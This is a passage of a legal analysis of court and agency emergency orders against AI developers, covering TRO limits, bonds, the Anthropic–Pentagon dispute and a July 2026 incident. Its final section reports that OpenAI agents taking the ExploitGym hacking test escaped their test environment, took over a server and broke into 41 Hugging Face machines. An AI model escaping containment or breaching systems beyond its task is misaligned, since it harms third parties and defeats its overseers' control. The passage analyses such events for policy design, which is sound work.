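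A trade-secret case shows that a court can practically narrow an order even when the technology is complicated. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that an engineer had taken about 14,000 files on self-driving cars to Uber. In May, Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files, to account for everyone who had seen them, and to keep the engineer away from its work on laser sensors. He let the rest of Uber's self-driving program continue. The ruling came 11 weeks after Waymo sued, so a careful hearing on technical evidence can take much longer than 14 days.

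### When an order outlasts its limit

Judges sometimes keep a TRO in force past the deadline because they still want evidence. In May 1971 a judge issued a TRO to stop the General Services Administration, a federal agency, from dismissing Jeanne Murray, a probationary employee. At the follow-up hearing, the judge wanted to question the official who had decided to dismiss her, but the government didn't produce him, so the judge continued the TRO until the official appeared.

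In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a TRO extended past Rule 65's limits without consent counts as a preliminary injunction. The government could therefore appeal, and the order had to meet the standards for a preliminary injunction. The order did not meet them because Murray had not shown that a temporary loss of salary and some reputation was irreparable harm.

In *Granny Goose*, which the Court decided two weeks later, the order against the Teamsters expired because no judge had clearly extended it, whereas the judge in *Sampson* had openly extended the order there. A developer whose TRO passes its deadline should therefore check whether the judge has expressly continued it. If the judge has issued nothing new, the order has lapsed. If the judge has continued it, the developer should obey and appeal.

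*Sampson* matters for AI because a developer might stall by keeping a key engineer away from the hearing, which would tempt the judge to extend the TRO until the engineer testified. It would be better to decide on the available evidence, count the absence against the developer, and issue a preliminary injunction if the applicant has met the standard for one.

### When a TRO can be appealed

Federal law allows immediate appeals from orders that grant or refuse injunctions, but courts have generally excluded TROs because they end so soon. According to Genetin's *Appealable TROs* (2023), the exceptions are TROs that followed a full evidentiary hearing, exceeded Rule 65's limits, had the effect of a final decision, or had the "practical effect" of an injunction. For this last exception, the Supreme Court also requires a threat of serious, perhaps irreparable, harm that only an immediate appeal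 could prevent (*Carson v. American Brands*, 1981).

The Supreme Court now seems to apply the exceptions generously. In *Department of Education v. California*, it voted five to four to treat a TRO over teacher-training grants as an appealable injunction. The majority thought the government probably could not recover grant money once it had paid it out. The states, meanwhile, had said they could keep the programs running in the meantime. Three days later the Court also treated Judge Boasberg's TROs on the deportation flights as appealable injunctions. A developer could likewise argue that it cannot recover two weeks lost in a race with competitors.

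Scholars disagree about whether this is a good development. Lindley and colleagues argue that the usual ban on appealing TROs has no basis in the current statute. The original 1891 law covered only orders issued "upon a hearing," which excluded the typical TRO of the time. Congress dropped those words in 1948, and apparently nobody noticed the possible effect on TROs. Lindley and colleagues add that most TROs now follow some hearing, so they should be appealable even under the old wording. An appeals court could then decide whether to speed up the case or suspend the order.

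Genetin thinks appeals should stay rare. The record behind a TRO is thin, which makes it hard for an appeals court to find mistakes or state clear rules. Three federal appeals courts (the Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuits) had adopted looser tests, and Genetin argues that these tests disproportionately favor governments and give judges too much freedom to choose cases. The law professor Vikram Amar warned in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Appeals of Temporary Court Orders Carry Risk for Justices* (2025) that lawyers in every other case would claim to meet any exception the Supreme Court created.

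Lindley and colleagues have the better reading of the statute, but Genetin's worry about thin records is especially serious for AI orders. Three appeals judges would be no better than one trial judge at reading untested server logs, and they would have less chance to question the people who collected the logs. An AI statute should let an appeals court suspend a term that would cause irreversible damage, such as an order to delete weights, and otherwise leave the matter to the follow-up hearing. It should give applicants the same access to the appeals court when a judge refuses an order, because the weights could be on a server abroad by the time of an ordinary appeal.

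### Back-to-back orders

An expiry date is a weak protection if the same official can keep issuing new orders. Congress had allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to suspend trading in a company's shares without a hearing "for a period not exceeding ten days." In November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a mining company it suspected of misleading investors. It then issued one ten-day order after another for more than a year, and later did so again for about another year.

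Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the company's shares and was not a lawyer, argued his own case against the SEC before the U.S. Supreme Court. The SEC responded that it had made a new decision about what investors needed each time it suspended trading. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Court ruled unanimously against the agency. It reasoned that a ten-day maximum would mean very little if the SEC could repeat it indefinitely, and that Congress had provided other procedures, with notice and a hearing, for longer suspensions. The suspensions had ended by then, but the Court decided the case because such short orders could otherwise keep expiring before a court reviewed them.

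*Sloan* would help a developer only if the AI statute did not address renewals. Many statutes permit them. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for example, the Secretary of Energy can order power plants to run in an emergency, and the Department of Energy has issued such orders recently. An order that may conflict with environmental rules can last at most 90 days, but the Secretary may renew it.

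The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on May 31, 2025. On May 23 the Department of Energy ordered it to stay available, and the department has renewed the order six times, according to its *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025) and *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). The seventh order runs until February 12, 2027, so orders that last up to 90 days each will have kept the plant open for about 21 months. The department has also renewed orders for plants in Colorado, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Washington state. On November 30, 2026, it announced what appears to be the third order for a plant in Orlando (Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026)).

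Review came too slowly to affect any single order. Opponents filed objections to the second Campbell order in September 2025. The department answered them in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) on January 21, 2026, two months after the second order had expired. A court did not rule on the first order until September 11, 2026, when the sixth was in force.

In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously ruled against the department. They held that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm from a power shortage that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. The plant's owner had spent years planning the closure, and both Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved it. Until then, the government had used the power for short crises such as blackouts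 caused by war or extreme weather.

Two months later, the department issued the seventh order anyway. It disagrees with the ruling and has asked the full court to rehear the case, a request still pending in mid-November (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). A group of states led by West Virginia supports a rehearing (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*).

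The department has a serious argument that the plant was needed. A spokesperson said that the emergency orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives, and that Campbell had supplied over 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, during severe winter storms (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). Environmental groups say there is no evidence the plant was ever needed to avoid an emergency. The owner has spent more than $300 million keeping it open (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, 2026). But even if the plant was useful during the January storms, that would justify an order for January much better than it justifies seven consecutive orders.

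More encouragingly, the department's lists show that most of the orders requested by grid operators and utilities in 2026 lasted a few days. In July, for example, the operator of a grid in the central United States obtained an eight-day order, got one extension of about a week, and then let it lapse. Someone outside the department had to ask for these orders, and the cause was usually temporary, such as a heat wave. The department began the Campbell orders on its own initiative, and their justification, a general shortage of power plants, could last for years.

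AI emergencies may divide in the same way. An intrusion usually has an end that engineers can recognize, so an order to isolate a cluster can lapse without much argument. The belief that a model is too capable has no natural end, so an official who holds it in March will probably still hold it in June. Final orders under the July FRONTIER Act would be renewable every 90 days, much like the Campbell orders. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders, so it does not force the official to reconsider.

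Three rules would prevent most of this. Only a judge should be able to extend the first order, and only once. An official who wants a second order against the same system should have to show new facts, not a new opinion about the old ones. Once a court has rejected the grounds for an order, the official should need the court's permission to use them again, even while an appeal is pending. If the court is wrong, this last rule could leave a real danger unrestrained for a few days, so the appeals court should be able to grant permission overnight.

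### Time limits for an AI emergency order

The following limits would suit an order to isolate a cluster or pause training. Congress or a state legislature could reasonably choose somewhat different numbers.

| Step | Limit | Reason | Case for a longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze while the judge considers the application | 24 hours | Stops transfers before anyone knows the facts | Witnesses may be hard to reach |
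| Agency files in court, if it acted first | 72 hours after its order | Leaves the judge four days before the order lapses | Staff may still be containing the incident |
| Applicant gives the developer its evidence | 24 hours after the order | The developer cannot answer logs it has not seen | Officials may need to remove secrets |
| Judge hears a request to narrow or lift the order | 48 hours after the request | Catches obvious errors, such as the wrong cluster | It takes witnesses away from preparing for the main hearing |
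| First order expires | 7 days | Gives experts time to check logs and repeat simple tests | Rule 65 allows 14 |
| One extension by a judge | 7 more days | Allows further tests if the first results are unclear | A full evaluation of a new model may take months |
| Judge rules after the hearing | 3 days, with the order still in force | A slow court should not release a dangerous system | The technical record may be very large |
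| Preliminary injunction comes up for review | Every 60 days | Models and safeguards change quickly | Repeated hearings are expensive |

A restraint without a preliminary injunction could last at most 17 days. For the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, a 17-day pause would idle about $100 million of computing. If an official renewed a mistaken pause as often as the Campbell orders were renewed, it would idle nearly $3.8 billion.

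The strongest objection to the seven-day extension is that outside experts may need far longer than two weeks to find out what an unfamiliar model can do. The judge in *Waymo* needed 11 weeks for a dispute about files and laser sensors. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September shows that a company can investigate and change its safeguards within about two weeks, but OpenAI knew its own systems and did not have to persuade a judge.

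Even so, by day 14 the applicant needs only enough evidence to justify a preliminary injunction, and the full evaluation can continue under that injunction. If the evidence is still too weak, the judge can lift the pause and keep the cheaper restrictions. An order to preserve logs costs the developer very little, so it could last for months. A ban on moving weights off the cluster is also fairly cheap and could reasonably last 30 days. The short limits matter most for a pause in training, which costs millions of dollars a day.

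The order should also state the exact time it expires. Under the federal rules for counting time, a period that would end on a Saturday usually runs until Monday, which is harmless for a legal brief but could keep a cluster idle for two extra days. With a fixed time, the applicant also knows when it must be ready. If the hospital's lawyers have not justified a longer order by 4:00 p.m. on March 9, the developer's engineers can then reconnect Cluster A.

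## Preventing and correcting wrongful orders

Some AI emergency orders will be honest mistakes. An official may misread an authorized test as an escape, or a technical error may cut off the wrong customers, as happened at No-IP. Officials will abuse other orders to help a favored developer's business or punish a company that has criticized the government. An expiry date limits the damage from both kinds. Compensation can also repair much of the harm from an honest mistake, but it does little to deter an official who wants to hurt a company and will pay nothing personally.

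### What security covers

A federal judge sets the amount of security that a private applicant must post. The judge usually has to estimate the restrained party's losses from sworn statements, and may ask for a token amount if the applicant is poor or the order will cost that party little.

The size of the bond matters because the restrained party can usually recover no more than that amount. In 1979 a maker of toilet valves won an injunction that delayed new plumbing at an Illinois prison. An appeals court later reversed it. The state claimed about $56,000 in losses, but the bond was only $5,000. The cap is usually justified on the grounds that applicants should know the most they could owe before they accept an order. Because of the cap, a federal appeals court in *Mead Johnson v. Abbott Laboratories* (2000) advised judges to err on the high side. A bond that is too large makes the applicant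 pay a somewhat higher fee, but one that is too small leaves the restrained party with losses it can't recover.

A pause in training would be hard to cover with a bond. Idling the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster for a week would cost $42 million, a sum few hospitals could guarantee. The $500,000 bond in the model order is reasonable only because that order lets training continue. If the network block failed and a cluster of that size had to stop, the bond would cover only the first two hours of losses.

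The federal government is traditionally exempt from posting a bond because the Treasury can always pay and because the cost of a bond should not discourage officials from enforcing the law. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because sovereign immunity generally prevents people from suing the government for damages without its consent, so the Treasury usually doesn't have to pay. A company that defeats the government can sometimes recover its legal fees under the Equal Access to Justice Act, but not if it is worth more than $7 million, which rules out every large AI developer. States often get similar treatment. Florida's rules, for example, let a judge waive the bond when the state is the applicant.

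In England, a private applicant for an interim injunction must normally promise to pay whatever damages the court later thinks fair, and the promise usually has no cap. AstraZeneca gave such a promise when it kept a competitor's version of a stomach drug off the British market in 2010. It lost the patent dispute and had to pay about £27 million. But judges usually don't require this promise from public authorities that are enforcing the law. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in 2013, when it declined to make the financial regulator promise to cover a bank's losses from a freezing order.

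American trade-secret law is more generous to people who suffer a wrongful seizure. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, they can sue the applicant for lost profits and goodwill, usually with legal fees, and for punitive damages if the applicant acted in bad faith. The applicant must post security, but the amount does not limit what third parties can recover. An AI statute that lets private parties seek emergency orders should copy these rules, since a company might otherwise risk a modest bond to stop a competitor's training run.

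### Compensation when the state is the applicant

Some laws already make the state pay for its mistakes. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, an inspector who finds an imminent risk to health can close a restaurant immediately. The local authority must then apply to a court within three days. If it misses the deadline, or the court finds that the risk did not exist when the inspector acted, the authority must compensate the owner for the loss. In the United States, a company that obeys an emergency cleanup order from the EPA can ask for its reasonable costs back, with interest, if it shows that it was not legally responsible for the pollution.

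Congress could create a similar fund for AI emergency orders. It should probably cover idle computing and the cost of restarting, which accountants can check, but not a lost lead over competitors, which a developer could value at almost anything. The fund should pay when the government fails to justify its order at the follow-up hearing, unless the developer caused the mistake by withholding information. It would sometimes pay a developer whose system was dangerous because nobody could prove the danger, but that seems tolerable at $42 million for a week's pause.

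If compensation for wrongful orders came out of the agency's own budget, officials might hesitate to act in a real emergency. Paying it from a general fund would avoid that problem but remove the financial reason to be careful. Publishing each payment, with the name of the official who signed the order, might restore some of that caution.

People who want strong emergency powers also have a reason to support a reliable compensation fund, because under Posner's formula it would make a justified order easier to obtain.

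### Mass orders against online sellers

American trademark cases show what can happen when ex parte orders become routine. A brand owner sues dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once, naming them in a sealed list called Schedule A. Before the sellers hear about the case, a judge issues a TRO that freezes their accounts at Amazon, eBay and other marketplaces. Most of the cases are in Chicago, where some judges have posted template orders for lawyers to fill in.

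In *A SAD Scheme of Abusive Intellectual Property Litigation* (2023), the law professor Eric Goldman found more than 3,000 of these cases and estimated that they had affected over 600,000 sellers, or about 200 per case. A typical order sets security at $10,000 for the whole case, which at that average is around $50 per seller. Goldman also calculated that suing the sellers separately would have brought the courts about $250 million more in filing fees.

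The freeze often covers money unrelated to the disputed product. In 2023, lawyers for the country singer Luke Combs won a $250,000 judgment against Nicol Harness, a Florida woman who had sold 18 unauthorized tumblers for $380. Amazon had locked about $5,500 in her account. The lawyers had notified her only by email, which she said she had missed. Combs apologized and offered her money.

Few sellers contest these cases. Many settle to get their accounts back, and many others never respond, so they lose by default. Some of those who don't respond are counterfeiters who know they would lose, while others would have to pay a lawyer more than the amount frozen. A high success rate for the brand owners is therefore weak evidence of how often the orders are right.

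The cases that sellers do fight suggest mistakes are common enough to worry about. In 2020, a Chicago judge issued an injunction against several hoverboard sellers for allegedly copying a patented design. Nearly two years later, a federal appeals court threw it out because the sellers had not received proper notice. In *The Counterfeit Sham* (2024), the law professor Sarah Fackrell argues that plaintiffs in design-patent cases like this one use the term "counterfeiting" to get drastic orders, although counterfeiting is a kind of trademark infringement and doesn't involve design patents.

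Brand owners have a good reason for secrecy, since an overseas counterfeiter can empty an account within minutes of a warning. But by August 2025 at least one judge who hears these cases, John Kness, had concluded that courts should stop handling them this way.

AI emergency orders would be much rarer than the orders in the trademark cases, and the largest developers can afford to contest them. A small developer that rents its machines is more like the trademark defendants, because its cloud company, like Amazon in those cases, would have little reason to question an order to cut off one customer. A judge should therefore consider each developer separately, and no order should include a cluster that nobody has examined individually.

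### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tests how well courts handle an alleged abuse. The case concerns government purchasing rather than AI training, but officials claimed that national security required immediate action and acted before giving the company a hearing, as they might with an AI emergency order.

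Defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

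The formal paperwork followed on March 3, under two statutes. The main evidence was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, that AI models are too opaque for the Pentagon to rule this out, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a recent operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

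Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had denied it a hearing, and that neither statute applied to its conduct. Two courts considered the same events because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under one of the statutes.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
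| Anthropic asked for interim relief | March 9 | March 11 |
| Interim ruling | Granted March 26, after 17 days | Refused April 8, after 28 days |
| Ruling on the merits | August 27, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, for the government, 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Ruling against the designation; further appeals possible | Exclusion in force; request for rehearing apparently undecided |

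The San Francisco case went to Judge Rita Lin, who had issued the TRO in *xAI v. Li*. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. Lin set the bond at $100 and delayed the injunction for seven days, so it took effect 34 days after the announcements. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

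In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Hegseth had also threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here." But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for the agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

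The D.C. Circuit judges weighed the harms differently from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints most of their April order. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm because it could not recover its losses from the government. But they thought it would be worse to make the military keep an unwanted supplier during an active conflict, so they declined to stay the designation. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

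In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. He attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not to its support for AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court considered any error in not holding a hearing harmless, because Anthropic received the evidence on March 19 and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

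Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 statute was about deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. At the argument in May, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

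### How quickly the courts corrected it

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because they apply different statutes. The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the 2018 statute covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate one. The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree mainly about urgency and motive.

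Both accounts of the motive have some support. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its security clearance, and got into trouble only when it refused a term the Pentagon wanted, which fits Katsas's explanation. The refusal explains why the Pentagon would drop Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that this part had no statutory basis.

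Seventeen days is fast for an injunction in a case with this much evidence, and the order removed the broadest restrictions, but it was slow compared with the harm. Several agencies cut off Claude on the day of the announcement, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

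The narrower exclusion has lasted much longer. The D.C. Circuit issued its final ruling 206 days after the March 3 determination. If the majority is right about the law, there was no mistake to correct, but the same delay would harm a company whose challenge was valid. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer would have to challenge an emergency order in the same court. If that court refused to suspend a pause and then took 206 days to decide, the 100,000-chip cluster would lose more than $1.2 billion of computing time.

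The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was asking the military to keep using its product, which weighed heavily against it in April. A developer challenging a pause would not be asking for that, so a court might be more willing to suspend the order. But an official's statement that a training run could kill thousands of people will weigh even more heavily in the government's favor.

### Whether judges defer too much

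Critics could argue that judicial review offers no real protection because judges defer whenever officials mention national security. *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is the worst example. The Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A federal judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction only in 1983, after researchers found that the government had withheld intelligence reports contradicting the army. In *Winter*, the Court deferred to the Navy's officers. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, points out that the September majority also relied on "more deference" to the Pentagon.

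In other cases, though, courts have ruled against the government. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued, and 42 days later a federal judge in Washington blocked the listing, finding the evidence thin. The Pentagon dropped the listing that May. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit itself ruled that the Pentagon should have given another Chinese company, Hesai, notice and a chance to respond before putting it on the same list, although Lin notes in her order that the court left the label in place. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive, and expects the full court to rehear Anthropic's case.

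Judges seem to be most useful when a dispute depends on a fact they can check. Judge Lin could find out whether Anthropic was able to switch off a deployed model because engineers on both sides could answer that question. A judge could not as easily check whether the Pentagon would be safer with a different supplier. An AI statute should therefore require judges to decide for themselves whether the reported events happened and what the order would do, and to defer to officials only on predictions and military needs. Officials could still win by predicting serious harm, but they would first have to prove the facts behind the prediction.

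### Safeguards against pretext

A statute should do more than ban orders with an improper purpose, because judges who study the same evidence can disagree about an official's motive, as Lin and Katsas did. A better test is whether the official would treat other companies the same way. The official should state in the order which facts justify it and confirm that they would justify an order against any developer. Months after the designation, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models. A statute could require that comparison on the first day. The applicant should disclose whether a competitor supplied the evidence, though a competitor may also be the first to notice a real danger.

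The official who assembles the evidence should also have no other business with the company. Michael was negotiating a contract with Anthropic while writing the memo that called it a threat. Even if he was sincere, the memo would have been more convincing from an official who was not negotiating with the company.

Requiring a named official to swear to the facts makes it easier to see when the government's claims change. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The requirement does less to deter false statements, because the Justice Department rarely prosecutes government witnesses. It did prosecute an FBI lawyer for altering an email used in the Carter Page surveillance case, but he was sentenced to probation.

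Random assignment prevents an applicant from choosing a sympathetic judge. This is a real danger in federal courthouses with only one or two judges, and in 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended assigning cases with statewide or nationwide effects across the whole district. But a random draw can still produce an unusual judge. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that President Biden appointed Lin, while Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, the two judges in the D.C. Circuit majority. One judge can issue a first order, but three randomly chosen judges would be better for any pause that lasts beyond the follow-up hearing.

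An independent advocate could argue against the order when the company is absent. This would help most when warning the company would be dangerous, or when the company is too small to hire a lawyer overnight. But an advocate is a poor substitute for hearing from the company itself. In Lin's view, the Pentagon misunderstood how Claude works, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anybody had asked. An advocate would need an engineer's help to correct a mistake like that.

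Publishing emergency orders takes little effort and is probably underrated as a safeguard. Goldman could count the trademark cases only because court records eventually became public, and by then the practice had spread to thousands of lawsuits. An AI statute could require the government to publish each order and its evidence within 30 days, with secret passages removed, and later to report whether the order survived its hearing. Officials tend to overstate how much they must keep secret. In the Anthropic case, the government eventually filed its entire record on the public docket.

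Reports to the legislature look like a weaker safeguard on this evidence. The statute in Lin's case required Hegseth to explain the designation to congressional committees. He sent the letters, but they did not describe any milder measures he had considered, and Lin, not Congress, stopped the designation. The AI Kill Switch Act also relies on a report to Congress, which would be more useful if an inspector general had to check it.

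Another government can sometimes provide a second opinion on an order. On March 30, California's governor ordered the state's security chief to review federal supply-chain designations, according to Fredly's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*. If the chief finds a designation improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. A state could not lift a federal order to pause training, but its engineers could examine the evidence and publish what they found.

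## Applying the procedures to the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI shut the agents down without a court or agency order. Both companies have since published accounts detailed enough to estimate what each emergency procedure could have done, and on which day.

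### From the first alert to the last checkpoint

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. The other, a research model of similar size that only a few employees used, did most of the damage.

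Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The victim's side comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags odd activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and OpenAI takes it offline |
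| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| July 13 | The break-in ends, probably because Hugging Face cuts the agents off (inferred) |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI system and says it has told law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
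| July 19, 12:03 | Another monitoring alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | The companies compare stolen credentials, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down the research model's family and locked its weights |
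| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more checkpoint from the same family and shuts it down |

The July 13 containment date is an inference. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week," and the agents' last recorded activity there was on Monday, July 13. Accounts also conflict slightly on when OpenAI first got in touch. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as July 16.

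The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to about 17,600 actions. Roughly two-thirds took place on the weekend of July 11 and 12, when most courts and agencies are closed.

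Officials knew by July 16 that an AI system had broken into Hugging Face, and by July 21 at the latest that the system was OpenAI's. OpenAI may have reported the incident to a government agency earlier, but its description of its initial response doesn't mention a report.

During its investigation, Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had known since July 5 that agents taking a hacking test had seized a server of that kind. If the two companies had shared this information on July 17, they might have made the connection three days sooner. But Hugging Face may not have found the server name by then.

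### An ordinary TRO

Hugging Face was the obvious applicant, since it had an injury of its own and a plausible claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also had good evidence from more than 17,000 logged events, which its staff used AI to analyze in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the attack data, so they switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. A court's technical advisers could have the same problem, so they should have a suitable model ready.

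Hugging Face lacked an identified defendant. Around July 13, it could have sued unnamed people, as Microsoft does with botnets, and asked for an order against the outside services the agents were using. It could not have named OpenAI until July 20. By then the break-in had been over for a week and OpenAI was already stopping the runs, so Hugging Face would have had difficulty showing that more harm was likely before a hearing.

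A narrow order might still have been justified. On July 21 a judge could have told OpenAI to preserve its logs, keep the copied data from spreading, isolate the research model's machines, and list every copy of the model. Such an order would have mattered because OpenAI took another two days to lock the weights and another eight to find the remaining checkpoint. OpenAI's lawyers could have joined a call the same day, so there would have been no good reason to exclude them. The order would have expired by August 4 unless the judge extended it.

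Hugging Face might not have wanted a TRO. In the statement OpenAI (2026) issued on July 21, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Victims often have business reasons not to sue a large AI developer, and if they don't sue, an ordinary TRO can't protect them or anyone else.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Secretary of Homeland Security could have acted under this bill on July 21, or a day earlier if OpenAI had called. The bill's reporting rule would not have required OpenAI to notify the government any sooner, because it gives a company 15 days to report after it becomes aware of a covered incident. Counting from July 20, the report would have been due on August 4. Even if the seized server that OpenAI found on July 5 had counted as a covered incident, the report would not have been due until July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

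Nobody died, and neither company has reported losses near $100 million, so the Secretary would probably have relied on loss of control, defined as the pursuit of an unintended goal. OpenAI could have answered that solving the test was the goal it intended and that only the means were wrong. That argument would probably have failed, because one of the definition's examples, a system that alters safety restrictions without permission, concerns how a system behaves, whatever its ultimate goal.

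The Secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop running the models, although it is doubtful that the bill gives the Secretary power over training or over a research model with no customers. OpenAI would have had until July 23 to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have had until about July 28 to answer. OpenAI could have petitioned the D.C. Circuit at any time until about September 19. The order would have had no end date.

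### Whether an escaped test is still a test

All of this assumes that the break-in was a covered incident. The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing," and ExploitGym was a structured test. The U.S. House draft defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to look for flaws, but it does not define "other structured testing."

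A developer would argue that the exclusion still covers testing that spreads beyond the test environment. OpenAI called ExploitGym "routine testing," and the agents were still trying to solve it when they reached Hugging Face. The drafters required a controlled environment for red-teaming but not for other structured testing, and courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose, because companies need to test dangerous abilities with the safeguards off and would do less of it if every alarming result could bring a federal shutdown order.

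The government would argue that the test ended at the edge of the test environment. Hugging Face's servers were not part of ExploitGym, and the company had never agreed to be a target. A break-in there was therefore "outside" the test in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the agents' instructions came from inside it. The government would also argue that the developer's reading would exempt almost any disaster that began as a test.

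The sponsors' statements help the government a little. The bill addresses this incident, according to the Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), which describes a model that escaped its testing sandbox. But the same sentence of the press release also refers to future incidents involving a "deployed" model. The draft bill is dated July 13, eight days before the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible, so its drafters were unlikely to have this case in mind when they wrote the exclusion. Courts also give press releases little weight.

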